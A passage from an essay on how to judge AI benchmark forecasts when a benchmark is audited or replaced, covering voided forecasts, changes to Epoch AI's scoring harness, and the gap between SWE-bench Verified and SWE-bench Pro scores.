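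The third way is to declare the forecast void. This is reasonable if the forecast was a claim about skill, but doing it often can distort a forecaster's record. People tend to audit benchmarks after scores level off near the top, so most of the voided forecasts would be about benchmarks on which models had improved quickly. The remaining forecasts would mostly be about benchmarks with slower progress, and a method that regularly underestimates fast progress could look better than it is.

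It seems best to compare the predicted score with the published one and to leave the separate claim about the model's skill unresolved unless a clean measurement exists. The forecaster should write down the rule for judging the forecast before the result is known, including whose scores count. Epoch AI, for instance, runs 484 of the 500 problems and made a major upgrade to its agent program in February 2026. The same model could therefore get different scores before and after the upgrade, and whether a forecast that didn't specify the program was right could depend on when the model was tested.

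Moving the forecast to another benchmark doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and Whale Alert reports that models scoring about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. Nobody matched the two sets in difficulty, so a prediction of 87% on one has no obvious equivalent on the other. A forecaster could have used models tested on both to estimate how the scores relate. But OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, so anyone who had switched in February lost the second target within about five months.
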